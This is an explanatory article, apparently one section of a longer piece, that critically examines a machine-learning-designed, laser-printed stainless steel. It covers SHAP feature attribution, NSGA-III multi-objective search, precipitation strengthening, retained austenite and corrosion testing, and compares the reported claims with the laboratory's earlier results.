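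It is also unclear how the team got from features to elements. SHAP divides a prediction among the model's inputs, and those inputs included quantities such as average atomic radius. The models may also have taken the percentages of the elements as inputs, or the team may have worked backwards from the features, which can go wrong. Suppose SHAP had linked high strength to a large atomic size mismatch. Swapping an iron atom for an aluminium atom adds about 27 times as much to the sum inside the mismatch formula as swapping it for a copper atom. Aluminium would then seem an excellent addition and copper nearly useless, although copper strengthens steel by forming particles. The team must therefore have included copper because of some other input.

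Looking for elements that improve both strength and stretch tends to rule out any element that adds a lot of strength but slightly reduces how far the steel can stretch, even though that trade-off might be worthwhile. Carbon often has this effect, and the recipe contains it anyway, so the SHAP analysis can't account for the whole recipe.

### What "interpretable" means here

Some models are interpretable because a person can read them, like a formula with three terms or a decision tree with four questions. A forest of several hundred trees is too large to read that way, so researchers explain its predictions afterwards with a tool such as SHAP. The word "interpretable" in the paper's title appears to have this second, weaker meaning.

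A SHAP explanation describes the model, which may be wrong about the metal. SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs whether or not the prediction is accurate, and the result depends on which samples are in the data. *MechProNet*'s plot links heat treatment with higher yield strength, but tempering weakens most plain carbon steels. A reader who took the plot for a general rule of metallurgy would wrongly expect tempering to strengthen those steels.

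A SHAP share also differs from the effect of leaving an element out. In the invented example, copper's share is 140 MPa, but leaving copper out lowers the prediction by 180 MPa, from 1,540 to 1,360, because it also removes the extra strength from the combination.

Correlated features cause a worse problem. Take two features, *x* and *y*, that happen to be equal in every steel in the dataset, and three models that add the following to a baseline:

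- 100*x*
- 50*x* + 50*y*
- 200*x* − 100*y*

All three models give identical predictions for every steel in the data, so no test on those steels can distinguish them. But for a steel in which both features are one unit above average, the usual version of SHAP gives *x* and *y* shares of 100 and 0 with one model, 50 and 50 with another, and 200 and −100 with the third. A researcher using the third model would conclude that *y* weakens steel, and might therefore drop an element from the list.

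Physicochemical features are especially prone to this because they are all calculated from the same recipe. When the computer fills in missing values from other steels, it can pair the average radius of one alloy with the electron count of another, creating an alloy that no recipe could produce. The model has no data near such an alloy, so its prediction there is unreliable, but it still goes into the average. A variant of SHAP avoids these impossible alloys by filling in only values that fit the known ones, but it can assign part of the prediction to a feature the model never uses, because that feature correlates with one it does use. Dropping near-duplicate features beforehand reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because a feature can depend on several others jointly without closely tracking any one of them.

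One reason to use SHAP is that it can reveal when an accurate model relies heavily on a feature with no plausible link to the property it predicts. An average error would not show this. Case Western Reserve University's *Shapley additive explanations for feature ranking in additive manufacturing* applies SHAP to directed energy deposition, the family of printing methods that includes LDED. The researchers trained a neural network on 40 features of the process and the material, then used SHAP to find which of them predicted tensile and yield strength well. They also examined the contributions of the remaining features to check that the model was consistent with the physics.

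SHAP also makes the later search much smaller. Trying five amounts of each of 12 possible elements means about 244 million recipes, but with four elements it means only 625. The team still has to print the steel and pull it apart to test it, so choosing the wrong elements with SHAP would probably result in a mediocre steel and some lost weeks.

Three of the four elements on the list (copper, nickel and aluminium) turned up in the tiny particles that strengthen the new steel, which offers some support for the list. But an experienced metallurgist could have named the same four without a computer. Metallurgists have hardened stainless steel with copper for decades. The common grade 17-4 PH contains roughly 16% chromium, 4% nickel and 4% copper, and other grades rely on particles of nickel and aluminium. So although the list is decent evidence that the models had learned real metallurgy, it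 does little to show that they had found anything new. A more direct test would be to print the same recipe without copper and compare the drop in strength with the drop the model predicts. The published accounts mention no such test.

### How NSGA-III searches for compromises

Once the elements are chosen, each candidate can be described by a list of numbers. For the new steel, the list could have nine: the percentages of seven elements, with iron making up the rest, plus a tempering temperature and time. Ten possible values for each would give a billion candidates. The conflict between goals is a harder problem. The strongest candidate is unlikely to be the cheapest or the one that stretches furthest, so there is no single best candidate.

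NSGA-III is the third version of the Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm, and Kalyanmoy Deb and Himanshu Jain published it in 2014. It compares candidates by dominance. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The candidates that no other candidate dominates are the best compromises, because improving any of them on one goal means giving something up on another. A typical run goes like this:

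1. The computer creates a first generation of, say, 100 random candidates within ranges that the researchers have set.
2. It estimates how well each candidate does on each goal.
3. It makes 100 new candidates by mixing the numbers of existing ones and changing a few at random, and scores those as well.
4. It pools all 200 and sorts them into ranks. Candidates that nothing dominates get rank one. The computer sets them aside, finds the undominated candidates among the rest, gives those rank two, and carries on.
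5. It fills the next generation with whole ranks, best first, until it reaches a rank that is too big for the places left.
6. It chooses from that rank using reference points, which spread the survivors across different kinds of compromise.
7. It goes back to step 3 and repeats the cycle, often for hundreds of generations.

A small example, again invented, has a generation of three, so the pool holds six candidates:

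| Candidate | Tensile strength (MPa) | Elongation (%) | Cost ($ per kg) | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,700 | 15 | 4.00 | none |
| B | 1,900 | 8 | 8.00 | none |
| C | 1,500 | 18 | 3.00 | none |
| D | 1,880 | 8.5 | 7.80 | none |
| E | 1,650 | 14 | 5.00 | A |
| F | 1,450 | 16 | 3.50 | C |

E is weaker, less stretchy and more expensive than A, so there is no reason to keep it. F is worse than C on the same three measures, so it can go too. That leaves four candidates for three places.

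To choose among them, the computer first puts the goals on a common scale. In a simplified version, the best value among the four counts as a shortfall of 0 and the worst as a shortfall of 1. In the order strength, elongation, cost, the shortfalls are:

- A: 0.5, 0.3, 0.2
- B: 0, 1, 1
- C: 1, 0, 0
- D: 0.05, 0.95, 0.96

A reference point is a fixed mix of shortfalls. For example, (0, ½, ½) means no shortfall in strength and equal shortfalls in elongation and cost. The computer draws a line from zero shortfall through each reference point and assigns each candidate to its nearest line. If the reference points are the three corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) and the three midpoints between them, A and C each have their own line, while B and D share one. B lies exactly on that line and D slightly off it, so the computer keeps A, B and C and drops D. Dropping D loses little because it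 is almost the same steel as B.

Reference points matter more as the number of goals grows. If *k* goals are unrelated, the chance that one of two random candidates dominates the other is 1 in 2^(*k*−1), which is 1 in 2 for two goals and 1 in 32 for six. With six goals, dominance therefore rarely ranks one candidate above another, and selection depends mostly on the reference points.

### The goals the team set

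Manufactur3D's description of the diagram lists four kinds of search target: cost, procedure, mechanical properties and corrosion resistance. "Procedure" presumably means a simple heat treatment, since the paper criticizes complicated ones. If the mechanical properties were counted separately as tensile strength, yield strength and elongation, there were six targets in all.

The team's models covered only those three mechanical properties, so the team needed another way to score cost, procedure and corrosion resistance. The press accounts don't describe these scores or give the ranges the team allowed for each element and for the heat treatment. The standard methods give some idea of the limits of such scores.

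An obvious way to score cost is to multiply each element's share of the weight by its price per kilogram and add up the results. At round prices of $16 for nickel, $30 for cobalt and $50 for molybdenum, those three metals add about $8.10 to the cost of a kilogram of a standard maraging steel and about $0.50 to that of the new steel. This score doesn't include the cost of turning metal into fine powder, so the percentage saving on a finished part would be smaller than the percentage difference between the two steels' scores.

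Corrosion resistance is harder to score from a recipe. Engineers often rank stainless steels by a rule of thumb called the pitting resistance equivalent number:

PREN = Cr + 3.3 Mo + 16 N

The symbols stand for percentages by weight of chromium, molybdenum and nitrogen. The new steel has a PREN of 15, all of it from chromium. PREN depends only on the recipe, but carbides that form during heat treatment can take chromium out of the surrounding metal. A search that relied on PREN, or on a simple minimum for chromium, would therefore give a treatment that ruined the steel's rust resistance the same corrosion score as one that preserved it. If the team used that kind of score, the good result in salt water was partly due to luck or to the team's own knowledge of metallurgy.

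Procedure could simply mean the number of heating steps or the total hours. It may not really have been part of the search. If each candidate could include only one temperature and one time, all of them were single-step treatments from the start.

Six hours at 480°C is also close to what metallurgists already do. The standard treatment for the highest strength in 17-4 PH is one hour at about 480°C, and maraging steels commonly get three to six hours at around that temperature. The dataset probably contained many steels treated this way, which would have given the model more evidence about such treatments than about others, so it would not be surprising if the search ended there. The choice is sensible, but it seems to confirm existing practice more than it offers a discovery.

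### What people decided

The researchers used a good deal of their own judgement in choosing the blend of elements, for example in leaving out cobalt and molybdenum. Manufactur3D omits this when it writes that the algorithm identified the blend.

If the team kept the two metals off the list of permitted elements, the search could not have proposed them. If the team allowed them and the models predicted extra strength from cobalt, some cobalt recipes should have been among the best compromises despite the goal of low cost, because a recipe qualifies if it is stronger than every cheaper one. A person would then have had to pass them over. The absence of cobalt would be the software's finding only if cobalt was allowed and the models predicted no benefit from it that a cheaper recipe couldn't match. The accounts don't make clear which of these happened.

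The allowed ranges can determine the amount of an element in the same way. If the best candidates all contain the most chromium allowed, whoever set that limit chose the chromium content. Researchers can easily check for this by widening the range and running the search again.

People also made the final choice. NSGA-III produces a set of compromises but doesn't rank them against each other. In the invented example, a maker of highly loaded bolts might want B, while a maker of cheap brackets that must bend before they break might want C. Some researchers choose by giving each goal a weight and adding up the scores, which still depends on their judgement but makes it explicit. The Hengyang team had to settle on a recipe it could order as powder, but the press accounts don't explain how it did so.

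The software was important because it could weigh nine numbers against six goals for thousands of candidates, which a person can't do. But "designed by AI" is a loose description, because people supplied the data and the goals and made the final decision.

### The prediction and the printed steel

The published accounts give a composition and test results for only one recipe. A caption in Manufactur3D refers to three "ML-optimized samples", but it probably describes a figure from another paper. The figure relates printer settings to density, porosity, hardness and corrosion, and none of its panels covers composition. It fits *Machine learning enhanced metal 3D printing*, a study of the common stainless steel 316L that Yuanjie Zhang and colleagues published in the same journal, the *International Journal of Extreme Manufacturing* (2025). They printed 54 samples with different settings, used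 machine learning to recommend better ones, and found that porosity affected corrosion resistance most, followed by hardness. Their recommended samples had a tensile strength of 609 MPa and an elongation of about 51%, so they were much softer than the new steel. There is no other sign that the Hengyang team printed a second recipe.

The press coverage doesn't give the predicted values for the recipe the team printed, so they can't be compared with the measured ones. The tests reportedly confirmed the predictions, but the match may be less close for elongation, which is usually the hardest of the three mechanical properties to predict. *Design of Fe-Co-Cr-Ni-Mn-Al-Ti Multi-Principal Element Alloys Based on Machine Learning* used a similar method for alloys that contain several metals in large amounts. Its researchers compared six types of model on 18 inputs and found that XGBoost, a popular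 form of gradient boosting, did best overall. They judged its predictions of tensile strength highly reliable. They advised using the predicted elongations mainly to rank alloys and spot trends, particularly among brittle alloys, where elongation depends on damage inside the metal that the inputs don't describe. They suggested adding inputs such as grain size and the amount and shape of the precipitates.

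The same difficulty could affect the new steel. Part of its stretch comes from small pockets of austenite, and a feature computed from the recipe doesn't show how many of them survive printing and tempering. A model could have predicted an elongation of 12% or 19%, missing the measured 15.5% by more than a fifth, and still have correctly marked the steel as ductile for its strength. Such a prediction is good enough for choosing what to print next, but not for designing a part without testing the metal first.

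Testing one recipe also can't show whether the software had the trade-offs right. The search depends on comparisons, such as how much strength a little more carbon would add and how much elongation it would take away. The team could test such a comparison directly by printing a steel with a similar recipe but a higher predicted strength and a lower predicted elongation. This would take a few more days in the laboratory.

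## Why the steel is strong and still stretches

Before tempering, the printed steel was much weaker and stretched only about half as far, so most of the explanation lies in how tempering for six hours at 480°C changed the metal. The reported gains imply that the untempered steel broke at roughly 1,320 MPa, after stretching by just under 8%.

The journal's release also gives the tempered steel's tensile strength of 1,713 MPa and elongation of 15.5%, but only *AI-Designed 3D-Printed Steel* gives the yield strength of 1,502 MPa and the spreads for all three figures. The spreads are narrow (1% for tensile strength), but they probably come from only a few samples. In an earlier study from the same laboratory, *Effects of Tempering on Microstructure and Properties*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) averaged three tests for each result, which is too few to show how much a steel varies from one print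 to the next.

That earlier study is the best guide to the structure of the new steel. Hongmei Zhu is the last author of both papers. The team used LDED to print a similar metal, 431 stainless steel with 2.5% copper added, which contained 16.5% chromium, 2.7% nickel and 0.11% carbon. Heating it at 600°C for one hour raised its tensile strength from 1,353 to 1,611 MPa, its yield strength from 1,003 to 1,334 MPa and its elongation from 11.8 to 16.3%.

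The stiffness measured in those tests is oddly low. Stiffness is stress divided by strain at the start of a tensile test, and for steel it is about 200,000 MPa. Zhao and colleagues got between 36,000 and 56,000 MPa and attributed the differences between samples to their changing shares of austenite and martensite, but both forms are much stiffer than that. More likely, the strain readings included some stretching of the testing machine and its grips. If the Hengyang team tested the new steel in the same way and read the elongation off the curve, 15.5% could be too high by about two percentage points. Measuring elongation from the broken halves avoids this error.

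### From powder to martensite

When the melted powder freezes, it forms tiny cells whose walls hold the most nickel, manganese and carbon. Printed steel keeps this pattern, which forged steel mostly loses during hours at high temperature. *Thermally tailored cellular microstructure enhances ductility in additively manufactured maraging steel* (2026) describes how the enriched walls in a printed steel can turn into a network of austenite when the metal is hot enough for austenite and the low-temperature crystal to coexist.

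As the metal cools further, most of it becomes martensite. In low-carbon steels, martensite forms laths, thin strips that lie side by side in bundles. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2024) found very fine laths and high hardness in a plain chromium steel straight after printing (*Microstructure and Mechanical Properties of Laser Direct Energy Deposited Martensitic Stainless Steel*). The 2024 Hengyang steel also consisted mainly of laths, visible under a scanning electron microscope.

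Researchers can tell the crystal forms apart with X-rays, which reflect strongly off a crystal only at certain angles that depend on the distance between its layers of atoms. Zhao and colleagues found martensite's main peak at about 44.5° and austenite's at about 43.6°. Before tempering, the austenite peak made up only 3% of the combined area of the two, so the steel contained little austenite. Some ferrite, the soft form that iron takes when it cools slowly, could have gone undetected because its peak lies almost on top of martensite's.

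A rule of thumb from welding suggests that the new steel starts out much the same. It adds up the elements that act like chromium, which favour ferrite, and those that act like nickel, which favour austenite:

chromium equivalent = Cr + 2 Si

nickel equivalent = Ni + 30 C + 0.5 Mn + 0.3 Cu

The symbols stand for percentages by weight. Zhao and colleagues got 18.5 and 7.25 for their steel. The same sums for the new steel are 16.1 and 8.6, which means less ferrite and a better chance of leftover austenite. The first sum leaves out aluminium, which also promotes ferrite, but the new steel contains only 0.4% of it.

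Metallurgists call the reheating by later layers an intrinsic heat treatment. Jägle, Sheng and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Maraging Steel Micro- and Nanostructure*, studied it with an atom probe, an instrument that pulls atoms one by one off the tip of a metal needle to map their positions. In steels whose precipitates form quickly, the reheating can produce many of them before the part leaves the printer. It can't have produced all of them in the new steel, since tempering still added about 400 MPa of strength.

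Reheating could also leave a part uneven, because the top layer is never reheated. This doesn't seem to have been a problem in the 2024 steel. Zhao and colleagues mapped the hardness of their ten-layer samples and found almost no variation.

### Six hours at 480°C

How far the trapped copper atoms can move during tempering depends on their diffusion coefficient, a measure of how fast they spread. Zhao and colleagues use this formula for copper in martensite:

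*D* = 300 × exp(−284,000 / *RT*) cm²/s

*R* is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. An atom that moves randomly for a time *t* typically ends up about √(6*Dt*) from its starting point. That distance is 9 nanometres after six hours at 480°C and about 80 nanometres after one hour at 600°C.

About one atom in 200 in the new steel is copper. A particle containing all the copper within 9 nanometres would be about 3 nanometres across. This figure is rough, partly because dislocations in martensite let atoms move faster, but it shows why a long treatment at a fairly low temperature leaves very small particles.

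Manufactur3D reports that the team found a dense network of nanoscale copper and nickel-aluminium particles after the heat treatment. In the 2024 steel, which had four times as much copper and was heat-treated at a higher temperature, a transmission electron microscope showed copper particles 3 to 11 nanometres across. This instrument sends electrons through a very thin slice of metal and can identify the crystal pattern and elements of a single particle.

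Copper and nickel-aluminium particles often form together. *Atom-probe study of Cu and NiAl nanoscale precipitation and interfacial segregation* examined another high-strength steel. In its martensite, some nickel-aluminium particles were on their own and others were joined to copper particles. The martensite had no copper particles on their own, so the nickel-aluminium probably formed first. The steel's austenite contained only copper particles.

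### Cutting through particles or going around them

A dislocation that meets a particle either cuts through it or bends around it. It can cut through when the rows of atoms in the particle line up with those in the surrounding iron. Nickel-aluminium fits iron well because the repeating unit of its crystal is 0.2887 nanometres wide, close to iron's 0.2866.

Cutting through a nickel-aluminium particle still takes extra force. Nickel and aluminium atoms alternate in the particle, and the dislocation shifts one half of it by one atomic step. This puts nickel next to nickel and aluminium next to aluminium, an arrangement with more energy, which the applied stress has to supply. According to *Characterization of Nanoscale Mn/Fe-Rich Intermetallic B2-NiAl in Ultra-Low Carbon Bainitic Steel*, this effect, called order strengthening, accounted for most of a 544 MPa rise in yield strength when particles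 of this type formed in a steel with very little carbon. Copper particles, which lack the alternating pattern, hinder dislocations mainly because they strain the iron around them and differ from it in stiffness.

If cutting takes too much force, the dislocation bulges through the gap between two particles. Its arms wrap around each particle, meet on the far side and join up, and the dislocation moves on, leaving a small loop behind. Bending a dislocation more tightly takes more stress, so narrow gaps are harder to get through than wide ones. The physicist Egon Orowan described this process in the 1940s. In its simplest form, his formula for the stress needed is:

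τ = *Gb* / *L*

Here *G* is the metal's stiffness against shearing, *b* is the length of one atomic step and *L* is the gap. For very small particles, metallurgists often use a version that allows for the pull between the two arms on either side of a particle and converts the result into added yield strength:

Δσ = [0.4 *MGb* / (π√(1 − ν))] × ln(*w* / *b*) / λ

λ = *w* × (√(π / 4*f*) − 1)

*w* is the average width of the particles where the dislocation's plane crosses them, about 0.82 of their diameter. λ is the average gap between the particles in that plane, and *f* is the share of the metal's volume they fill. For steel, *G* is about 80,000 MPa and *b* is 0.248 nanometres. *M* is about 3 and accounts for the crystals' different orientations. ν is about 0.3 and measures how much the metal narrows as it stretches.

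An upper limit for *f* follows from the recipe. If every aluminium atom paired up with a nickel atom and all the copper left the iron, the particles would fill about 2% of the metal. The table uses that figure with a range of illustrative diameters:

| Particle diameter (nm) | Gap, λ (nm) | Added yield strength if dislocations go around (MPa) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 1,610 |
| 10 | 43 | 740 |
| 20 | 86 | 440 |
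| 40 | 172 | 260 |

Dislocations would need about 1,600 MPa of extra stress to go around particles 3 nanometres across. Tempering added only about 400 MPa of tensile strength. The particles must have contributed somewhat more than that, because tempering also softens the martensite, but hardly four times as much. So dislocations in the new steel probably cut through most of the particles. Manufactur3D's statement that the particles "pin" defects makes the defects sound less mobile than they are.

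### Why large particles weaken the steel

Larger particles are generally harder for dislocations to cut, but easier to go around, as the table shows. Dislocations take the easier route, so the steel is strongest at the particle size where both routes are about equally hard. It loses strength if the particles grow beyond that size.

The precipitates grow because atoms at the surface of a small particle have fewer neighbours to hold them than atoms on a flatter surface. The small particle's atoms therefore escape into the iron more easily, drift away and join larger particles nearby, a process called Ostwald ripening. The gaps between particles widen, although the total amount of precipitate hardly changes.

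Zhao and colleagues tracked the effect at 600°C. Their steel's hardness on the Vickers scale, which is based on the size of the dent a diamond leaves, rose from 431 as printed to 466 after half an hour and was 461 after one hour. After two hours it fell to 419, softer than before tempering. Tensile strength and elongation also fell between one hour and two, and electron microscope images showed much coarser particles. Ripening may not have been the only cause, because the amount of austenite had also increased.

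Some steels resist ripening very well. In *Effects of nanoprecipitates on mechanical properties*, Jiang, Li and colleagues kept a maraging stainless steel at 500°C for 100 hours, and its tensile strength rose by 783 MPa to 2,068 MPa. Six hours at 480°C may therefore be well short of the point at which the new steel starts to soften. The reported results cover only one time and temperature, so they don't show where that point lies. This matters to manufacturers because thick parts heat up slowly, so their surfaces spend longer at full temperature than their centres.

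### Which particles do most of the work

Copper alone is unlikely to explain the new steel's gain of about 400 MPa in tensile strength, although press accounts name it first. The steel contains only 0.6% copper, while the 2024 steel had 2.5% and gained 258 MPa from its best treatment. *Effect of Cu on the Microstructure and Mechanical Properties* reports that adding 3% copper to a stainless steel with 13% chromium raised its yield strength by 139 MPa after two hours at 600°C. Scaled down from that result, 0.6% would add about 28 MPa if the effect is proportional to the amount of copper, or about 62 MPa if it rises with the square root of the amount, as simple theories of dislocations cutting through particles predict. The finer particles that form at 480°C might add more.

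Nickel-aluminium is a better candidate than copper. It could fill about 1.6% of the metal, three times as much as copper, and it gains strength from the ordered arrangement of its atoms. *Precipitation mechanism and mechanical properties of an ultra-high strength steel* describes an earlier steel, also designed with the help of computers, that combines both kinds of particle and reaches about 1,900 MPa with an elongation of about 10%.

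Carbides could be a third source of strength. *Concomitant Precipitation of Intermetallic b-NiAl and Carbides in a Precipitation Hardened Steel*, by Jakob, Hörnqvist Colliander and colleagues, describes a steel that was hardest after about six hours at 520°C, a treatment close to the new steel's. It contained 2.4 million nickel-aluminium particles and about 440,000 carbides per cubic micrometre. The carbides were mostly rich in chromium, and they often sat against nickel-aluminium particles, where they had presumably started growing. If the new steel has as many nickel-aluminium particles per cubic micrometre, each would be at most about 2.3 nanometres across.

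The new steel has enough carbon to form carbides, and its chromium has time to move into them. Zhao and colleagues found chromium carbides 17 to 23 nanometres across in their steel. They argued that these form before the copper particles because, by their calculation, chromium moves several hundred billion times faster than copper at 600°C. They appear to have mixed up their units, since the energy in their chromium formula, 59,900, makes sense in calories per mole but they used it as joules. When that value is converted to joules, chromium moves about three times as fast as copper at 600°C and travels roughly 20 nanometres in six hours at 480°C. That is far enough to form small carbides, which would strengthen the steel but tie up some of the chromium that protects it from rust.

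Chromium can also harden steel without carbon. Near 475°C, iron with more than about 12% chromium tends to separate into chromium-rich and chromium-poor regions a few nanometres wide. This makes the metal harder and, if it goes far enough, brittle. The new steel has 15% chromium and is tempered only five degrees from that temperature. Its elongation of 15.5% suggests that any separation was mild, although a slow pull is less likely to reveal brittleness than a sudden blow. An atom probe could measure how much of the chromium had clustered and how much copper and aluminium had left the iron. Those measurements would make it possible to work out how much each cause contributed to the 400 MPa, which cannot be done just from knowing that copper and nickel-aluminium particles are present.

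### How austenite delays the break

Particles make the steel strong but would normally reduce how far it can stretch. Steels that rely on nickel-aluminium particles often begin to neck after stretching by less than 5%. The team attributes the new steel's 15.5% stretch to small pockets of austenite in the martensite. According to Manufactur3D, these pockets change their crystal structure under tension, which prevents brittle failure.

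When strain turns a pocket of austenite into martensite, the new crystal is harder and takes up slightly more room. This expansion creates new dislocations in the surrounding metal. The change happens first where the metal has stretched most, so it hardens the spot where a neck would start. Metallurgists call the effect transformation-induced plasticity, or TRIP.

The austenite helps the steel stretch only if it turns to martensite at the right time. Austenite that is barely stable changes at the first small strain and is used up before the steel is close to necking, while very stable austenite never changes. The atom-probe study of copper and nickel-aluminium particles found carbon and manganese, which both stabilize austenite, concentrated at its boundary with martensite. The austenite there contained no nickel-aluminium particles, and their absence would help the pockets of austenite stay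 soft while the martensite around them hardened.

Some of the austenite in the new steel may be left over from printing, and some may have formed again during tempering. Re-forming usually takes higher temperatures, but Max-Planck-Institut für Eisenforschung's *Advanced design of a ductile 2 GPa Fe-Cr-C martensitic-austenitic steel* shows that austenite can re-form well below 480°C. In a steel with 13.6% chromium, carbon moved out of the martensite and collected at the boundaries, where austenite grew. One minute at 400°C was enough to give a tensile strength of 2,000 MPa with good ductility. That steel contained 0.44% carbon, nearly three times as much as the new one, so the new steel probably grows less austenite this way.

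Copper also helps austenite form. In the steel with 13% chromium, 3% copper raised the share of re-formed austenite from 7.7 to 12.1% by volume, and the researchers saw the TRIP effect when they broke samples with a sudden blow. Under the microscope, Zhao and colleagues found austenite in their tempered steel both as thin films and as larger blocks among the laths. The austenite peak in their X-ray measurements grew from 3 to about 12% of the combined area after one hour. Some of that growth may come from copper, because the peaks of austenite and larger copper particles nearly coincide.

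But more austenite didn't always mean more stretch. After two hours at 600°C, the austenite peak was larger than after one hour, yet the samples stretched less. Besides adding austenite, tempering relaxes the strained martensite and grows particles. Relaxing the martensite could by itself make a steel more ductile.

The broken ends of the samples provide some further evidence. When metal tears slowly, the broken surface is covered in dimples, the halves of tiny holes that grew and joined up, while brittle metal splits along flat planes. Manufactur3D shows two fracture surfaces, one with dimples, cracks and flat planes and the other almost entirely dimpled, but its captions don't identify the samples. In the 2024 steel, the freshly printed metal had the mixed surface and metal tempered for up to an hour had the dimpled one, and the same is likely here. That fits the doubled elongation, although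 the dimples would look much the same whether austenite or softer martensite was responsible.

The team could observe the particles and the pockets of austenite directly. The claim that the austenite changes during stretching needs a comparison, such as X-ray measurements of the same sample before and after pulling, and the press accounts give no such figures. It would also help to know how far the steel stretched before it began to neck. The steel that Jiang and colleagues tested had a total elongation of 9.3%, but it had stretched only 3.1% when necking began. If austenite delays necking in the new steel, a much larger share of its 15.5% elongation should come before necking.

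## How well the steel resists rust

Heating the steel at 480°C for six hours makes it strong, but also gives its carbon time to combine with chromium, the element that keeps the steel from rusting. The steel reportedly loses 0.105 millimetres a year in salt water, which is respectable for such a hard, cheap steel. But it is far from rust-proof, and the same laboratory had already printed a steel that corroded about five times more slowly.

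### The chromium film and how carbides weaken it

Rusting is an electrical process. At some spots on a wet steel surface, iron atoms give up two electrons each and dissolve. The electrons travel through the metal to other spots, where oxygen and water take them up:

Fe → Fe²⁺ + 2e⁻

O₂ + 2H₂O + 4e⁻ → 4OH⁻

The dissolved iron reacts with more oxygen and water to form rust, which is porous and flakes off, so the metal underneath keeps corroding. Chromium oxide, Cr₂O₃, is dense and sticks to the metal. Once it covers the surface, metal atoms can leave only by diffusing slowly through the film, which can cut the corrosion current a thousandfold. Metallurgists call steel in this state passive. Below the 10.5% chromium that makes a steel stainless, the film contains too much iron oxide to seal the surface.

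The usual chromium carbide in steels of this type is Cr₂₃C₆, in which each gram of carbon binds 16.6 grams of chromium. If all the carbon in the new steel went into this carbide, the rest of the metal would still contain 12.7% chromium on average, enough for the steel as a whole to stay stainless.

The damage is local because chromium atoms move slowly. Small carbon atoms can reach a growing carbide from far away, but its chromium comes from the metal right beside it. A shell of metal about 15 nanometres thick can supply all the chromium for a carbide 20 nanometres across if the shell's chromium content falls from 15% to 10%. Chromium travels roughly 20 nanometres during the new steel's tempering, which is far enough to deplete the shell but leaves little time for chromium from further out to refill it.

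A chromium-depleted shell around a single carbide does little harm, but carbides tend to form along the boundaries between crystals, where their shells can merge into a continuous path for corrosion. Metallurgists call this sensitization. Partly for this reason, suppliers of the common martensitic stainless steels 420 and 431 usually advise against tempering them between about 425 and 600°C. The new steel's heat treatment falls within that range, so its corrosion resistance needs an explanation.

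### Whether copper keeps the chromium in place

The team credits copper for the steel's rust resistance. According to Manufactur3D, the researchers found that copper particles expel chromium as they form, which keeps the chromium evenly spread through the metal. The article gives no measurements to support this.

Growing copper particles plausibly push chromium into the surrounding steel, because solid copper dissolves almost none of it. But copper could fill only about 0.5% of the new steel's volume, so clearing all the chromium out of that space would raise the level elsewhere from 15% to about 15.1%. If the nickel-aluminium particles contained no chromium either, the level would reach 15.3%. Carbides could lower it by 2.3 percentage points, so expelled chromium can't make up for a large loss to carbides.

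Copper could still help by hindering the carbides, for instance by occupying the boundaries where they would otherwise form. The laboratory's earlier work gives little support for that. In *Microstructure and Properties of the LDEDed Cu‑Bearing Martensitic Stainless Steel*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) printed 431 stainless steel with five copper contents from 0 to 3.5% and tempered it at 600°C for an hour. In the version with 2.5% copper, they found chromium carbides and copper particles side by side. They also cite a study of a steel with more carbon, in which carbides formed before copper particles between 450 and 600°C. If the order is the same in the new steel, the copper particles form too late to stop the carbides.

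Near 475°C, the iron itself can also separate into chromium-rich and chromium-poor regions, and copper wouldn't obviously prevent this.

An atom probe could settle much of this by mapping the chromium around carbides and copper particles in the tempered steel. A simpler check is to print the same recipe without copper, temper it the same way and compare how the two steels corrode in salt water. In a standard electrical test for sensitization, laboratories raise the sample's voltage until a film covers the surface, then lower it and measure the current. The film breaks down first over metal that is low in chromium, so a large current as the voltage falls is a sign of such zones.

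### What was measured in salt water

The press accounts give the result of the new steel's corrosion test but not the salt concentration, duration or method. Two quite different experiments can produce corrosion rates in millimetres a year.

One method is immersion, in which a technician weighs a sample, leaves it in salt water, cleans off the rust and weighs it again. At 0.105 millimetres a year, a sample with a surface of 10 square centimetres would lose about 16 milligrams in a week. Such tests can run much longer than a week. *Study of the Corrosion Resistance of 316L Stainless Steel* (2021), a master's thesis on steel printed by directed energy deposition, used a 635-hour test in 3.5% salt water, with an examination after each of five stages.

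The other experiment is electrical and takes minutes. The sample sits in salt water with a platinum electrode and a reference electrode. An instrument sweeps the sample's voltage from low to high and records the current. At one voltage, called the corrosion potential, the dissolving metal releases electrons as fast as other reactions take them up, so no net current flows. Researchers find how fast the metal dissolves at that point by plotting the logarithm of the current against voltage and extending the straight parts of the curve back to the corrosion potential.

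Zhu and colleagues used the electrical method at room temperature in 3.5% salt water, which is about as salty as the sea. The team probably tested the new steel the same way, since Hongmei Zhu led both projects.

Faraday's law links the corrosion current to the loss of metal:

*r* = *iM* / (*nFρ*)

Here *r* is the depth of metal lost per second and *i* is the current per unit of area. *M* is the mass of a mole of the metal (55.85 grams for iron), *n* is the number of electrons each atom gives up, *F* is the charge on a mole of electrons (96,485 coulombs) and *ρ* is the metal's density, about 7.8 grams per cubic centimetre.

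A rate of 0.105 millimetres a year corresponds to a current of 9.0 microamperes per square centimetre if only iron dissolves and each atom loses two electrons. Including chromium, which loses three electrons per atom, raises the figure to about 9.6. The conversion that Zhu and colleagues used in 2023 gives 10.8. All three values are close enough to 10 to use that figure when comparing this steel with others.

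### The laboratory's earlier steels corroded at very different rates

The closest comparison is the 2023 study by Zhu and colleagues, who made five versions of 431 but measured corrosion in only two. The table compares those results with the new steel's, using Zhu and colleagues' conversion to calculate the new steel's current.

| Steel | Chromium (%) | Carbon (%) | Copper (%) | Corrosion current (µA/cm²) | Rate (mm a year) |
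|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 431 without copper | 16.5 | 0.11 | 0 | 15.8 | 0.153 |
| New steel | 15 | 0.16 | 0.6 | 10.8 | 0.105 |
| 431 with 2.5% copper | about 16 | 0.11 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.020 |

If the tests were comparable, the new steel corrodes about 30% more slowly than plain 431 but about five times as fast as the version with 2.5% copper. *AI-Designed 3D-Printed Steel* quotes the team as claiming "exceptional corrosion resistance" for the new steel, which is hard to reconcile with the laboratory's own result from three years earlier. The search had to balance corrosion resistance against strength and cost, and the resulting recipe has less copper and more carbon than the earlier steel. Both changes probably reduced its rust resistance.

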